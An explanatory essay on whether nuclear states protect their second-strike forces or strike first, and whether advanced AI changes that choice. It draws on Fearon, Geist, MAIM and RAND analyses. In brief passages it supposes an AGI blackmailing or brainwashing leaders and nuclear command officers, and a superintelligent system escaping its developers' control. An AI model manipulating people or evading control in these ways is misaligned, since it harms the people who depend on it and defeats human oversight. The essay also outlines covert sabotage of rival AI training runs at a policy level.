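# Survivability Investment or Preventive War: How Nuclear States Responded to the Fear of Losing Their Deterrent, and Whether AI Changes the Choice

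## The choice between protecting a deterrent and striking first

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the threatening state has a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that this capability is the cornerstone of deterrence. As long as two rivals both have this capability, a first strike by either would be suicidal.

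The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to whether a state has this capability. In the 1950s American retaliation depended on bombers, some of them at bases close to the Soviet Union. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, warned that in a crisis Soviet leaders might be tempted to destroy those bombers on the ground. As RAND's *Striking First* (2006) summarises his argument, vulnerable weapons threaten the other side without necessarily deterring it.

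A state that expects to lose its second-strike capability can make its weapons harder to destroy or the order to fire them harder to block, an approach called survivability investment, or hedging. Or it can attack before its rival is ready. The United States, the Soviet Union and China each faced some version of this choice, and each put its effort into protection. Scholars disagree about whether a state that feared an AI-enabled attack on its arsenal would do the same.

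### Kinds of attack

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to destroy so much of the arsenal in a first strike that the enemy cannot retaliate in a way that matters. Writers often conflate the two, but the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), point out that a state might also hit military targets to punish or to coerce. Decapitation is a strike on leaders and communications, meant to stop surviving weapons from receiving an order to fire. Lalwani adds that missile defence can also undermine a second strike, since good enough defences could stop whatever the victim manages to launch.

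A state starts a preventive war because it expects the balance of power to worsen and would, as RAND puts it, rather fight sooner than later. A state pre-empts because an enemy attack seems imminent and it wants to strike first. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the standard example of pre-emption, and arguably the only clear one in a century. Preventive motives are more common. In 1914, for example, German leaders' belief that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat helped to push them into war. The political scientist Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* (2011) that pre-emptors do not want war but see no way out of it, whereas preventers want a war in the short term to avoid a worse one. International law accepts genuine pre-emption as self-defence but usually does not accept prevention.

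Preventive attack is a broader category than preventive war. It includes limited strikes, such as Israel's 1981 air raid on the Osirak reactor in Iraq, as well as sabotage and cyberattack. A government that would never start a nuclear war might still be willing to damage a rival's programme in these ways.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons when sensors indicate incoming missiles, before those missiles land. A state that adopts it intends to retaliate, but if it fired on a false alarm, it would be striking first.

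### How states protect an arsenal

There are five basic methods, and each obstructs an attacker at a different point.

- Hide the weapons. A submarine on patrol gives the attacker no position to aim at, and seawater blocks radar, so the search depends mostly on sound.
- Move them. A missile on a truck may have driven away before the warhead arrives, even if the attacker's last sighting was correct.
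- Harden them. A concrete silo forces the attacker to land a warhead very close by. For the American silos of the early 1980s, Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, put the distance at about 300 metres for a half-megaton weapon.
- Multiply them. A larger arsenal uses up more of the attacker's warheads, and a more varied one means that several different kinds of attack must all succeed at once.
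- Secure the order to retaliate. Spare command posts, backup communications and arrangements for passing on launch authority keep a decapitation strike from silencing weapons that are still intact.

Most large nuclear powers combine these methods. The United States keeps a triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarine-launched missiles, which the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) described as a hedge against the failure or destruction of any one part. In 1981 GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, listed survivable command and communications as a requirement alongside survivable weapons. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China move some of their missiles around on trucks, which American governments have considered politically impossible at home. The methods can also conflict. A missile on a truck is harder to find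 than one in a silo, but much easier to destroy once found.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a state has N weapons, and an attacker aims k warheads at each of them. Every warhead has a probability p of destroying its target. A weapon then survives one shot with probability 1 − p and all k shots with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected number of survivors is about

N(1 − p)^k

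Bunn and Tsipis analyzed the case that most worried American planners at the time, a Soviet attack on 1,000 Minuteman missile silos. A perfectly reliable Soviet warhead had a 63 percent chance of destroying a silo, so one warhead per silo would leave about 370 missiles, and two would leave about 137. This was the sort of figure behind public alarm about a "window of vulnerability". But missiles sometimes fail, and with a more plausible reliability of 75 percent, each warhead's chance of destroying a silo falls to about 47 percent. The same 2,000 warheads would then leave about 278 missiles.

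For a silo, p depends above all on accuracy. A standard approximation is p = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²), where r is the distance within which the warhead destroys the silo and CEP (circular error probable) is the radius of the circle inside which half the warheads fall. With r at 300 metres and a CEP of 250 metres, this gives the 63 percent above. Halving the CEP to 125 metres raises p to 98 percent. Lieber and Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 percent in 1985 to about 90 percent three decades later. With two warheads aimed at each of 200 silos, that increase would reduce the expected number of surviving silos from about 166 to 2.

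The formula assumes that the shots are independent, but they are not. If the attacker has misjudged the gravity field or the winds along a route, every warhead that flies that route misses in the same direction. Bunn and Tsipis compare this to expecting the average of 2,000 dice rolls and getting the result of a single roll. Explosions also throw up dust and debris that can wreck warheads arriving later, an effect planners call fratricide. When Bunn and Tsipis assumed that every uncertain quantity was unfavorable to the attacker, the share of silos destroyed fell from 72 percent to 45 percent.

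Shared errors widen the range of possible outcomes and lower the average. The Congressional Budget Office calculated that a future, more accurate Soviet force might destroy over 90 percent of the silos, but that there was a 5 percent chance it would destroy only 75 percent, leaving 250 missiles instead of 100. If each silo had an independent one-in-ten chance of surviving, the number of survivors would almost always fall between about 70 and 130. A leader deciding whether to attack has to consider the worst outcomes in the range, because the surviving missiles would be aimed at his own country.

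The other large assumption is that the attacker knows where everything is. That holds for silos, which satellites can photograph, but not for submarines or trucks. If the attacker has located only a fraction f of the weapons, the expected number of survivors becomes

N(1 − f) + Nf(1 − p)^k

If an attacker has located 90 of 100 mobile launchers and aims two warheads at each of them, each with a 90 percent kill probability, about eleven launchers survive. Better warheads would hardly change the result, because ten of the survivors are launchers the attacker never located. Failing to locate a single submarine would matter even more, since one boat can carry as many as 200 warheads. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, a simulation of Russian attacks on American silos assumed flawless missiles and no fratricide. The largest attack still left about 100 missiles in their silos, and the United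 States would also have kept about 1,000 warheads on submarine-based missiles.

The formula also applies only if the weapons stay where they are until the warheads land, so it does not cover a state that launches on warning. It counts every surviving weapon as usable, which might not be true after a successful decapitation strike.

### Leaders and weaker states

A state's potential gain from striking first depends heavily on whether it is ahead of its rival. The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. For some years afterwards, the United States could still have done far more damage than it would have suffered, but its advantage shrank each year. A state losing its lead in this way can consider war while it is still ahead. Levy expects the preventive motive to be strongest when the chance of winning now is high and the losses from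 fighting now would be low, and to weaken when the state can protect itself in another way, such as by arming or finding allies.

China never had a nuclear lead. Its leaders had reason to fear that a much stronger United States might become able to destroy their small arsenal, but attacking first would not have removed that danger. China had too few long-range warheads to aim even one at each American weapon, so most of the American force would have survived and could have destroyed China in reply. Levy uses this kind of reasoning to explain why weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones, though he counts Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. He also quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death", which fits the weaker state's position better than the leader's.

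When a weaker state holds back, its restraint is weak evidence of caution or principle, because it had no promising attack to turn down. Restraint by a stronger state is better evidence. The Soviet Union of the early 1980s doesn't fit either category well, because its arsenal was roughly as large as the American one, yet its leaders feared that a sudden strike might kill them before they could give an order.

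### Doing both

Weapons that protect a deterrent can also make a first strike more feasible. In the late 1970s the United States was considering the MX, a large and accurate missile that could have moved at random through underground trenches or among shelters. Mobility would have protected it from a Soviet first strike. But the missile could also have destroyed Soviet silos, and the Congressional Budget Office warned that Soviet leaders might not be able to tell an American force built for a second strike from one built for a first. In a crisis, that uncertainty might have given them a reason to fire before they lost their own missiles. The Belfer Center brief predicts that the strongest powers will be able to field survivable forces and potent counterforce weapons at the same time.

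A state may spend heavily on survivable forces in peacetime and reject preventive war, yet still plan to strike first if it believes an attack is coming. During the Cold War, American planners wanted the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend Western Europe, even while they were building forces that could survive an attack. Investment in protection therefore does not show that a state had given up on striking first. The narrower question in each case is whether leaders who expected their position to get worse started a war over it, or invested in protection and waited.

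### The three cases

| State | Period | Position | What its leaders feared | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1949–1954 | Leader losing its advantage | A Soviet arsenal able to devastate American cities | Debated preventive war, rejected it, and built up their own forces |
| Soviet Union | 1974–1985 | Rough equal | Decapitation, especially by the Pershing II missiles that reached West Germany in 1983 | Built Perimeter, a backup system for sending the order to retaliate |
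| China | Mid-2000s to 2020s | Weaker state | An American disarming strike, with missile defences to stop the survivors | Put long-range missiles on trucks, then dug large fields of silos |

Other accounts cover different periods. RAND dates the American case from 1945 to 1955, which includes the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and also records that the United States launched no attack.

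AI has reopened the question mainly because it might raise f, the share of an arsenal that an attacker can locate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, argues that AI-based intelligence work could reveal the positions of warheads, missiles and submarines, making preventive strikes more feasible. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed with Lalwani by 80,000 Hours, doubts this, at least for submarines, because an attacker would have to find all of them at the same moment. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, contends that a large lead in AI could let one nuclear power disarm another. *superintelligence vs the second strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that earlier weapons arrived slowly enough for rivals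 to protect themselves, and that AI may not give them that time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a policy that relies on preventive attack short of war, in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the project.

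## The view that threatened states will protect their arsenals, as before

Some scholars expect a nuclear state frightened by a rival's AI to protect its arsenal, as nuclear states have done in the past. They claim that protection will still work against an opponent with much better AI, and that governments will choose it over war. They have argued the first claim in far more detail.

The political scientist James Fearon gives the fullest version of this view in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He uses "AGI" for anything from current models to machines that far exceed human ability, because he wants his argument to hold across that range.

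### Fearon's argument

Fearon argues that until nuclear weapons existed, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a big economy and a big army gave real protection. A nuclear state can destroy the cities without winning any battles. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a minuscule economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon infers that a state that grew rich and rearmed with the help of AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one unless it could carry out a disarming strike or had a nearly perfect missile defence. He thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either.

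A disarming strike against a large, varied arsenal would have to destroy several submarines at the same time, along with mobile launchers, bombers that might be hidden or in the air, and buried stores of spare weapons. Each attack would depend on sensors, software, missiles and people all working as intended, so the whole strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps. Automating the work people do would only add more hardware and software that could fail.

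A plan with more essential steps is more likely to fail, as a simple calculation (not Fearon's) shows. Suppose a plan has 1,000 independent steps, all essential, and each works 99.9 percent of the time. The whole plan then works with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. For a 95 percent chance of success, each step would need to work about 99.995 percent of the time. Real plans can survive some failures because planners add backups, and Fearon grants that an attacker might tolerate some minor equipment failures.

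More importantly, he argues that the attacker could not know the odds of success. Engineers can find and fix faults in a national air traffic system, which is also enormously complex, because it runs every day, but a disarming strike would happen only once. Simulations could stand in for tests, and AGI might improve them, but every simulation rests on assumptions about the enemy, and leaders would struggle to tell whether an improved simulation was more accurate or just more convincing.

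An attacker could rehearse some parts of the operation. Navies practise trailing foreign submarines in peacetime, and missile crews carry out test launches. But nobody can rehearse the whole operation against an enemy who is on alert and may be using countermeasures for the first time. The testing problem therefore applies less to finding the weapons than to destroying all of them at once.

The defender, meanwhile, can keep changing the problem. Fearon describes several ways to do this, most of which the defender could use without AGI.

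- Decoys. Every convincing fake is another target that the attacker has to investigate or destroy.
- Randomization. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, no computer can predict the choice before the order goes out, because the information it would need is out of reach.
- Air-gapping, which means cutting a computer system off from outside networks. Some orders have to travel by radio, but Fearon would be surprised if strong encryption, combined with printed tables of random codes, could not protect them.
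- Other means of delivery. A state could hide weapons on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the rival's own territory. Fearon asks why smugglers who can move huge volumes of drugs across a border could not also move a small nuclear device.

He also passes on a suggestion from a colleague, Andrew Lim, that if AI makes the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies cannot follow.

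Fearon admits that he has no answer to one threat, an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the officers who run its nuclear command system. Air-gapping would not help against this. He doubts that nuclear vulnerability would be among the five worst problems in such a world.

A less extreme possibility is that AI improves the odds of a disarming strike without making them good. Fearon imagines that state B's first-strike option against state A gets better while A's forces stay the same, and writes that "nuclear history suggests that this will encourage state A to take countermeasures". He adds that how quickly and effectively A responds will depend on many political and organizational circumstances. The essay *superintelligence vs the second strike* disputes the point about speed.

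The claim about how states will behave depends mostly on that sentence about nuclear history, and Fearon gives little evidence for it. His main example is Russia, which developed new ways to deliver warheads, including the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon, apparently in part because the United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and was building missile defences. He also argues that fear of a rival's AGI would not justify attacking first, but this is advice, which frightened leaders might not follow.

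### Geist on deception and the limits of computing

Fearon takes part of his technical case from Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence under uncertainty*. Geist, who works at RAND with several of Fearon's editors, disputes the idea that enough sensors and computing power will eventually reveal everything on a battlefield. American officers have predicted such visibility for decades. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force said it would become possible to find and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth in the first quarter of the 21st century.

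*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons for doubt. One is that data can be wrong, because sensors break and enemies plant false information. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory about which are unreliable, and the data cannot fully supply that theory because they may be unreliable too.

Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. Many different arrangements of forces could have produced a given set of sensor readings. More readings rule some of these out, but they also make the calculation longer, and the work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power. For example, if three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are (20!)², or about 6 × 10^36, ways to match the detections to one another. Good algorithms avoid checking every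 possibility, but no known method is guaranteed to solve every large problem of this type quickly. An attacker hunting mobile launchers has to finish the calculation before the launchers move.

Lin admires the book but identifies two gaps in this argument. Intractability results usually describe the worst case, and ordinary cases may be much easier. An approximate answer also often takes far less computing than the best one. Solving ordinary cases or finding approximate answers might be enough for a commander on a conventional battlefield.

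Neither helps as much with a disarming strike. The defender chooses how to arrange its forces and will try to make the attacker's problem as hard as it can. An attacker relying on an approximate answer that misses one submarine could lose many cities. Approximations also depend on assumptions about what the data will look like, and Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that a clever opponent could exploit those assumptions.

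Geist and Blumenthal go further and suggest that AI may help hiders more than finders. In a generative adversarial network, one program produces fakes and another tries to spot them, and both improve through the competition. Researchers have used this method to make photographs of people who do not exist. Geist and Blumenthal think a military could use it to produce false sensor signatures of missiles, or scenes too confusing for people or machines to interpret. They call such systems "fog of war machines". The hider can train its system on complete data about its own forces, while the finder has only the data it has collected, some of which the hider may have planted.

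The article is from 2019, when tracking systems were only starting to use machine learning, so its account of how badly they perform in difficult conditions is out of date. The hider's advantage in data does not depend on the technology in the same way. Lin makes the related point that a defender can test countermeasures against a simulated attack on its own forces, which it knows well, but the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures will be.

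This view probably doesn't depend much on the stronger claim that even a superintelligent machine could not solve the problem. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure he would go that far, and the rest of his argument requires only that the problem stay very hard. Fearon, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani all cite Geist, and his influence makes their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

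### Three ways to undermine a second strike

In the same interview, Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider whether AI could help an attacker find and destroy the weapons, disable the command system, or stop the retaliatory missiles in flight.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. An optimistic attacker might use AI to combine data from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellite radar. The detectors register the disturbance a steel hull causes in the magnetic field around it, and the radar looks for faint wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could patrol the gaps. Winter-Levy replies that covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which have little endurance, and that some sensors would have to sit in waters where an enemy could sabotage them. A navy could also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick,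 who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

The Cold War record is a little less reassuring. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy does not think the United States ever came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, but he accepts that similar periods of vulnerability could occur again.

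Mobile launchers look more exposed. Intelligence agencies probably already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and AI does well at tasks like picking out a known type of truck from so much data. In most public models of an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. Better tracking shrinks that area, so the attacker needs fewer warheads.

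Defenders have cheap countermeasures. They can hang netting over roads, drive at night or under cloud, make the trucks faster and build decoys. Convincing decoys can be very effective. An attacker who has located 90 of 100 launchers and aims two warheads at each needs 180 warheads. If the defender adds four decoys for every launcher, and the attacker finds 90 percent of the launchers and decoys but cannot tell them apart, the attacker needs 900 warheads to destroy the same number of launchers. If AI can distinguish the decoys from the launchers, the attacker again needs only 180. In a crisis the defender might also shoot down satellites, though that would be very provocative.

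The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, some states have bunkers about 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon, so locating them would not help an attacker much. Hacking is the more plausible danger. Winter-Levy says these networks almost certainly have weaknesses, and he is less confident about command systems than about any other part of his argument.

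He gives several reasons to think a cyberattack would fail anyway. States run multiple networks on different software, and some equipment may not be digital at all. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time. If the victim discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real target. Fearon adds that the damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But even a short delay could help an attacker who used it to hunt for launchers and submarines. Some states have also prepared for losing contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

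Missile defence is probably the least promising route. The defender has less than 30 minutes to detect, track and hit what may be hundreds of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, and a decoy often costs much less than the interceptor used against it. Winter-Levy mentions American discussions of a system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but training it would require data from the enemy's missile tests, and the enemy could stage those tests to make the data misleading. New defences also take years to build, and rivals would see the work and have time to respond.

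Whether a first strike seems worthwhile depends on how much success the attacker requires. Most academic theorists think that an attack that destroyed 90 percent of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would still be a disaster for the United States, because the remaining 10 percent would devastate it. But American policy has long pursued damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. Leaders who think this way might value an attack that was far from perfect. Winter-Levy regards how much success is enough as a political question that technical analysis cannot settle.

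AI could change a leader's calculations by limiting the damage from retaliation, well before it made a disarming strike possible. This makes the technical claim harder to defend and gives the threatened state more reason to invest in protection early.

Lalwani doubts that even a perfect tracking system would lead to an attack. She imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this and then order hundreds or thousands of nuclear launches on that basis.

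### Protecting the AI sector itself

A state that fears a rival's progress in AI might attack the data centres, chips and researchers behind it, as MAIM proposes, rather than the rival's nuclear weapons. Some analysts therefore want states to protect their AI industries much as they protected their arsenals.

Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). His *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) offers an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He thinks the Cold War stayed cold because each side could retaliate whatever the other did, and that a policy of threatening to attack first gets this logic backwards.

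Under his proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States would write the promise into its doctrine. The United States would also gather much better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, partly to detect accidents and misuse, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The most important element is resilience. The United States would hide and disperse parts of its AI sector, harden the rest, build in spare capacity and actively defend the sector against hackers and physical attack. It would also protect the rest of society by strengthening cybersecurity and infrastructure and preparing the public to cope with disruption.

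Mazarr's confidence depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, with some fields advancing long before others. If so, a rival would never face a single moment when it had to attack or accept defeat. He acknowledges that leaders who expected a sudden breakthrough might behave very differently, though he sees little sign so far that American or Chinese officials expect one.

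*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, April 2026) also draws on what stabilized the Cold War rivalry. It proposes that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled military capabilities its rivals produce. The priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, however fast it comes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. The strategy does not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

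In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller explains why protection matters so much for AI. A state can discourage an attack on its AI projects by making the attack unlikely to work, by threatening to retaliate, or by offering rewards for restraint. Threats work poorly against sabotage and hacking because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible, but protection works without identifying the attacker.

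The comparison with nuclear forces is imperfect, however. A submarine deters attack because it can survive and retaliate, whereas a data centre that survives only keeps running. A data centre is also much harder to hide, because it cannot move and needs a very large supply of electricity.

Protecting an arsenal reassures a state that has fallen behind in AI, whereas protecting data centres mostly helps the state that is ahead. It could also make the other side more anxious, because that side would lose the option of sabotage and still fear a disarming strike. Mazarr's promises of restraint are meant to ease that anxiety, but he concedes that the United States and China trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem on their own. A rival that was sure of its nuclear forces would have less to fear from an AI sector it could not attack, so the two kinds of protection would probably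 work better together than alone.

### The dangers that remain

None of these authors thinks protection makes the world safe. Fearon accepts that if AGI weakened second-strike forces as states now deploy them, restoring them would be expensive and could bring new dangers. Winter-Levy gives examples of these. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents. A state that fears its messages will be intercepted may communicate less with its forces. One that fears decapitation may let lower-ranking officers order a launch, which makes retaliation more certain but also raises the risk of an unauthorized or mistaken launch.

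But Geist and Blumenthal expect better deception to produce a "more jittery world", because each side would know that the other was hiding something but not what. Even sincere attempts at openness might fail, since an inspector could never rule out fake evidence. The uncertainty that discourages an attacker would also leave the defender unsure whether its own protection was good enough.

Fearon thinks a calculated nuclear attack in peacetime is unlikely because it would be so uncertain and leaders would rarely see enough to gain from it. He is more worried about an intense crisis or the first days of a war, when each side might fear that the other was about to strike. Such an attack would be pre-emption rather than preventive war. He cannot rule this out, and his only proposed remedy is to make second-strike forces more robust.

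## The view that advanced AI makes preventive attack more likely

Fearon's case against a disarming strike rests on how hard it would be to destroy a large nuclear arsenal. A state that feared a rival's AI could attack easier targets. Data centres, power plants and chip factories are large and cannot move, and wrecking a few might delay the danger without attacking the rival's nuclear forces. Writers who expect AI to provoke preventive attacks mostly have this kind of attack in mind, and MAIM is the best-known version of their argument.

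### Why rivals might not wait

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out MAIM in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

They argue that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence would see no safe outcome. The rival might lose control of the system, which could then threaten everyone, or keep control and gain weapons that nobody could resist. They compare the gap in power in the second case to the one between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. Better safety work by the rival would therefore remove only the first danger.

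Proponents of this view also cite people who reasoned this way about nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell contemplated war against the Soviet Union while the United States was still the only nuclear power, and in the 1960s American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened, so these cases are stronger evidence that leaders are tempted to attack preventively than that they will do so.

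The paper describes a ladder of possible actions against a rival's AI project:

- Espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where it is vulnerable.
- Covert sabotage. Insiders could tamper with the training data or with the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Hackers could degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints.
- Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
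- Physical attacks on data centres, which they think would probably be unnecessary.
- Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Training runs often go wrong on their own, so engineers may not be able to tell covert sabotage from a bug. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the leading state could protect itself well. Burying a very large data centre would cost far more than building it above ground and take several times as long, and the centre would still depend on power plants an attacker could reach.

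MAIM is partly a prediction that rivals will threaten AI projects in this way whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine, because sabotage is relatively easy. It is also a policy for keeping that threat orderly. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. They would also build large data centres far from cities and use inspections to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary commercial service. If this worked, there would be few attacks, because a state that expected sabotage would not make the bid.

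### An option between war and waiting

In 1950 an American government worried about the growing Soviet arsenal could start a war that might kill millions, or it could wait and spend heavily on its own forces. It had little prospect of slowing the Soviet programme cheaply or in secret. A state facing a rival's AI project may be able to slow it that way with a cyber operation, which would cost far less than a war or a rearmament programme.

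A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. Let G be what the attacker gains if the attack works, p the probability that it works, C the cost of carrying it out, q the probability that the victim retaliates severely, and L the loss from that retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile when pG is greater than C + qL, or in other words when

p > (C + qL) / G

Suppose, in invented units, that the gain from a successful attack (G) is 100 and the loss from severe retaliation (L) is 200. A missile strike with a direct loss of 10 and a 30 percent chance of severe retaliation would need at least a 70 percent chance of success to be worthwhile. Covert sabotage with a direct loss of 1 and a 2 percent chance of retaliation would need only a 5 percent chance. A leader who would never risk a missile strike might therefore try sabotage many times.

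Karl Mueller makes a similar point in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues. Nearly everything in conventional warfare is expensive, so poor odds usually deter an attacker. But some attacks on AI cost so little that a state has hardly any reason not to try them, even when it expects to fail. Retaliation in kind may not deter it either, because a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI projects to damage the leader's more valuable ones.

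Sabotage loses its advantage if it carries a real risk of nuclear war. With L at 10,000, a 1 percent chance of retaliation makes any attack not worth the risk, even one certain to succeed. Mueller warns that small wars can grow out of still smaller incidents, and that an attack subtle enough to deny may be too limited to achieve much.

Even a limited delay could help a state worried about its nuclear forces. The state could use the extra months to disperse its weapons or repair weaknesses in its command system. Sabotage would then support survivability investment instead of replacing it.

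### Fear, and how accurate it has to be

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, gives the warning that bears most directly on nuclear forces. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, he imagines a state that believes a rival will soon have AI able to neutralize the state's nuclear deterrent instantly. He writes that the "perceived imperative to strike first" could become overwhelming even if the state had incomplete information. He calls the result preemptive war, but this is closer to preventive war.

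Brundage does not find the Cold War reassuring, because the two sides took a long time to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and also invested in diplomacy, contacts between their militaries and confidence-building measures. He thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, as it already does in business. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people.

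Brundage's warning is short, and he does not say how likely such an attack is or what it would hit. The target matters because the rival would also have nuclear weapons, so a nuclear strike would invite the destruction that the frightened state was trying to escape. If leaders felt the pressure he describes, they would probably look first for a way to disable the AI project.

Mueller explains why such pressure might arise even if Fearon is right about the technology. Deterrence depends on what leaders believe about AGI. Enthusiasts have claimed that it could enable attacks no other state could resist, defences that could stop a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and the manipulation of a rival's politics. Leaders who believed even one of these claims might see losing the race as a threat to their country's survival.

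Governments have limited influence over these beliefs. Mueller advises the United States not to oversell the military potential of AGI while it leads and China feels insecure. But he concedes that companies and individuals have louder voices and a strong incentive to oversell, because grand claims attract investment. A Chinese leader might therefore get an alarming picture of American AI mainly from claims meant to attract investors.

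Some beliefs could also make a state less likely to attack. Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to use faster. If so, an attack would harm a project they expected to benefit from. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller himself sees no clear reason for deterrence to fail more often over AI than over other disputes, unless leaders come to think that AI has made the world much more dangerous. But he compares a China facing decisive defeat in the race to Japan in 1941, which attacked a stronger opponent out of desperation.

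### Which state is more likely to attack

The most systematic treatment is by Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from 2025. They leave aside whether AGI is technically feasible and consider what states would do if it upset the balance of power. Their framework has four variables:

- The expected shift in power. A large, fast and lasting shift creates more pressure than a slow or reversible one.
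- How well the available preventive strategies would work.
- How much those strategies would cost.
- Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes an expectation that the rival, once stronger, will make excessive demands.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the conclusion that the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The odds rise further if leaders expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops AGI first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up, and the pressure to attack falls. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argues that people who advise governments could therefore make war more likely by explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become.

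Burdette and Demelash argue that leaders might "roll the iron dice" and attack if they believed both that AGI would leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that might destroy them anyway. This is a demanding condition, and between nuclear powers the hardest part to meet is the belief that general war could be avoided. Burdette and Demelash suggest making the condition even harder to meet by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that an attack on a few sites could not stop AGI development.

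*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyses three scenarios for preventive military action. It finds that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

The four variables suggest why. A state that already has AGI knows what it stands to lose, and the technology may have given it better ways to attack and more protection against retaliation. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has to act before it knows how much AGI will matter, and against a rival that may be stronger. Leaders and weaker states differed in a similar way in older preventive wars.

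The finding weakens the claim that fear for a nuclear deterrent will lead to war. A state with that fear has usually fallen behind in AI, so it would be attacking to prevent a monopoly, which is the less likely kind of preventive attack. The state ahead in AI might attack its rival's AI projects to keep its lead, but that would give the rival even more reason to protect its nuclear forces.

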